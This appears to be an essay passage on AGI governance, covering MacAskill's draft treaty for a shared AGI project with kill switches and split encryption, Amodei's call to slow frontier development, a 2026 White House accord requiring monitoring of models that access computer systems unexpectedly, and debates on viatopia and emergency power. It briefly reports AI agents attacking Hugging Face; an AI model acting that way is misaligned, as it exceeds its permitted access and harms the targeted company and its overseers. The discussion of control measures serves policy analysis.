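MacAskill and Rose Hadshar looked to Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model of shared control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because most uses of human-level AI will be commercial. MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Non-members that also stopped would receive cheap access to the project's AI and some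 of its shares, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Each country's votes would depend on its shares, and companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, including at least five besides the United States. The founders' agreement is the more important safeguard, because the United States could hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and all the other shares carried votes, it would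 have 52 votes out of 77.

Half the data centres would be in the United States, and every founding government could shut any of them down with a "kill switch". The project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that decrypting a model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures would make it harder for an American government to seize everything, but perhaps not impossible, because a model has to be decrypted before it can run and soldiers who occupied a data centre might be able to disconnect its kill switch.

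Some readers called the plan a recipe for a power grab, and MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026) that there was "a huge tension" in it. He defends it mainly as better than a project run by the United States alone. He argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five would is about 0.03 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because the same technology would strain all of them. The coalition could also fail if only its strongest member became authoritarian. MacAskill also argues, without assuming the risks are independent, that every other member would want the project's AI to refuse to help an American president stage a coup, so a treaty could settle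 that question before any president had reason to object.

The plan has other drawbacks. It calls for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring human-level AI sooner. MacAskill accepts this in return for the ability to stop and start development. A committee of governments might be slow, and a project without China could lead to a race. The United States would have the strongest reason to join if its leaders expected AI to improve explosively, but MacAskill thinks they are more likely to see it as another technology like electricity. He supports the plan only tentatively and does not intend to develop it further.

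### Slowing the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that AI companies should slow down but does not ask for a complete halt. His reasons included early signs that AI was improving itself and an attack that July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the three steps he proposed. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Next, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments, including authoritarian ones, would do the same.

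Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right." Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law, which could otherwise stop competitors from agreeing to slow down. Altman replied that companies need not wait for a waiver or new legislation to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He is right about evaluators, since any company can let them in on its own. But slowing down does need an agreement, because a company that does it alone may lose its customers to the others.

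In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown could help it keep its lead. Outside evaluators are a partial answer because they could catch a company that broke its promises. They would be much less useful if the company could choose them or dismiss them after an unwelcome report.

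Countries have a similar problem, which *How to Make the Future Better* analyses as a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both go slowly, but could gain by secretly speeding up. MacAskill thinks repetition makes cooperation easier, because spies would soon discover cheating and the other country could respond. Suppose a period of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and a period of racing is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 5 once, and both race from then on. If d is the chance of another period, restraint is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so restraint is at least as good whenever d is 0.5 or more.

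These numbers are invented, but they show that MacAskill's argument requires a later period in which cheating can be punished. There might not be one if a single period of cheating could produce a permanent lead. He would reply that neither government wants an economy that doubles every six months, because its leaders could lose their positions amid such rapid change. This would reduce the gain from cheating, though probably not for a leader who expected to win everything. Limits on new power stations or chip factories would be easier to enforce than limits on software, because inspectors can count buildings.

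### Limiting what anyone can do with AI

The fourth response is to make AI less useful for seizing power, whoever owns it. It addresses the risk factors that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified, such as AI with hidden loyalties. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies, that more than one branch of government oversee it, and that security rules restrict even senior executives' access. Ordinary citizens would also have AI advisers capable enough to tell them how to defend their democracy.

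AI could also help enforce these limits by refusing to take part in a coup, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its constitution. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that an AI's character would matter most in rare cases, such as a constitutional crisis or the design of the next generation of AI. He thinks AI could have broad "prosocial" drives and push back when a user ignores other people's interests, but he doesn't want it to promote one moral theory.

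A few people at a few companies make these decisions now. Someone who distrusts governments may trust those people even less, and the companies could later train the refusals out. Independent evaluators could check what each model does, but someone with political authority would still have to decide what counts as illegitimate. This response therefore works best in a country whose courts and legislature already function.

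### What had been agreed by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced an executive order at the same time, and that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

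Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models accessed computer systems in unexpected ways. Each was to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

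These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but a voluntary accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that hasn't. The controls the White House described are also better suited to AI that disobeys than to AI that obeys harmful orders. An auditor looking for models that break into computers might find nothing wrong with a model that carried out an illegal order from a president or chief executive.

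The United States and China agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before travelling to China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These aims would make an accidental conflict less likely, but none of them limits how fast either country may develop AI. Bessent also warned against illusions about how much the two countries differed on AI.

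American controls on chip exports have the force of law, although successive administrations have changed which chips they cover. Anthropic, by contrast, could rewrite Claude's constitution, and companies could break their promises to admit evaluators. No government has set up a shared project like the one MacAskill designed.

### Keeping options open

All four responses leave open what a society should do with its freedom once it is safe. Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* suggest a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it could be worth spending many centuries on this.

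Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could wait so long. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, and growth on that scale changes society radically. Governments that wanted to finish thinking before such changes would have to prevent them, perhaps by banning settlement in space and the development of AI. Goldstein and Salib add that liberal societies have been debating values for centuries, so it is unclear what new institution the proposal requires.

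*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) replaces the long reflection with a broader idea, "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares this to the advice that a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life should get a good education. A viatopia would probably be rich, peaceful and at very low risk of catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible and help better arguments win, and its institutions would be hard to overturn. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims directly at an ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which helps little when many huge problems arrive at once.

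Viatopia need not last long, he adds, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking in a short time. That partly answers the objection about growth but raises another. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that completes the reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions most people reject. If society must obey the AI, the process is illiberal, but if the AI may only argue for its conclusions in public, people might ignore them. The second option still seems acceptable, because anyone who takes part in a free debate risks being ignored.

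Goldstein and Salib also object to MacAskill's formal definition, which requires a viatopia to have an expected value of at least 50 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. They give the example of a well-meaning coup that has an expected value of only 10 per cent but a 20 per cent chance of reaching the 50 per cent threshold. Liberal institutions would be certain to achieve 45 per cent, so they would have no chance of reaching it. Goldstein and Salib are not certain which plan MacAskill's view supports, or whether the answer would change if the liberal plan were worth only 15 per cent.

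MacAskill's essay contains a partial reply, because he counts the whole history of a society as part of the outcome. Someone could therefore hold that a future which began with a dictator seizing power can't be near-best, however benevolent the dictator. This would exclude the coup, but the problem would return if a legal gamble had the same odds. A simpler reply is that the definition of viatopia describes a state of society and doesn't imply that anyone should maximise the chance of reaching it. A supporter of viatopia who cares about expected value should choose the liberal plan at 45 per cent, and also at 15 per cent, since both are better than 10 per cent. Goldstein and Salib's example is a good reason not to treat the 50 per cent line as a target.

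Commenters on the essay raised more practical doubts. David Mathers asked why people who have always been bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia, and noted that MacAskill's list did not mention concentrated power. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree about which arguments are better, so they may also disagree about whether a debate is going well. Simon suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to viatopia. Ord replied that even a perfect market can leave billions of people poor, and that the redistribution needed to prevent this might contribute more to reaching viatopia than the markets themselves.

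A more modest way to keep options open is to have major new laws and institutions expire unless a later generation renews them, as *How to Make the Future Better* suggests. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat itself began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill would use temporary rules for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own other star systems. If AI made events move much faster, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

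### How the belief can do harm

Illiberal measures can seem reasonable to people who believe that the next few years will decide everything. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei's January essay described humanity as entering a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wanted to spur those institutions to act, but a president who agreed that they were too slow might decide to govern without them.

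Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. After an arsonist set fire to the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government obtained a decree that suspended civil liberties. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell twelve years later. A mistaken fear of losing can also keep a race going. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost all his colleagues carried on. Li Si likewise argued for immediate conquest by claiming that the opportunity was unique.

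The belief that the period is decisive also makes restraint between rivals harder to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the prospect of future cooperation stops each country from cheating. A government that thinks the next breakthrough will settle everything has no such reason to hold back. If it suspects that its rival thinks the same, it may race even though it would rather not.

Defenders of the belief can answer that ignoring a real danger is no safer, because if an autocracy could gain permanent control of the world, a democracy that refused to compete might lose its freedom anyway. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about human extinction favour having very few powerful actors, perhaps only one, to get the world through the period. He called this "not an insane view" but rejected it, for much the same reasons he doubts a benevolent dictatorship.

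His position also shows how the belief can count against emergency power. If AI could make a foreign dictatorship permanent, it could do the same for a domestic one. Suppose a democracy that follows its normal procedures has a 20 per cent chance of losing its freedom to a foreign autocracy, and giving its president unrestricted control of AI would halve that chance. Let q be the probability that the president never gives the power back. The country's chance of staying free is 80 per cent under normal procedures and 0.9 × (1 − q) under the president, so giving the president control lowers that chance if q is above about 11 per cent. People who expect AI to make rulers irremovable can hardly assume that q is smaller than that.

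### If the belief is false

Some of these measures would be worth having even if human-level AI is many decades away, or if it arrives soon but settles nothing permanently. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies without AI, so courts and legislatures should oversee automated police and armies. Independent evaluators would also be useful, since AI agents have already attacked a real company.

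Slowing development would have a larger downside, because it would delay new medicines and other benefits. But a short delay is reversible and would give companies time to fix faults that have already caused harm. Democracies would also have ordinary reasons to maintain strong defences and protect their technology from theft. Extreme measures to stay ahead would be hard to justify, though, because they could provoke a war over an advantage that rivals would eventually copy anyway.

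The proposal for a coalition with a monopoly on advanced AI depends most on the belief that the period is decisive. Without an approaching emergency, its members would have banned their competitors and created a dangerously powerful organisation for little benefit. Preparing the plan takes much less effort than carrying it out, and MacAskill drafted the treaty partly so that governments would have something better than an improvised treaty if political opinion suddenly changed. A two-century halt to growth would be an enormous sacrifice, while a law that expires after 20 years does little harm if legislators misjudged the danger, because a later legislature can let it lapse.
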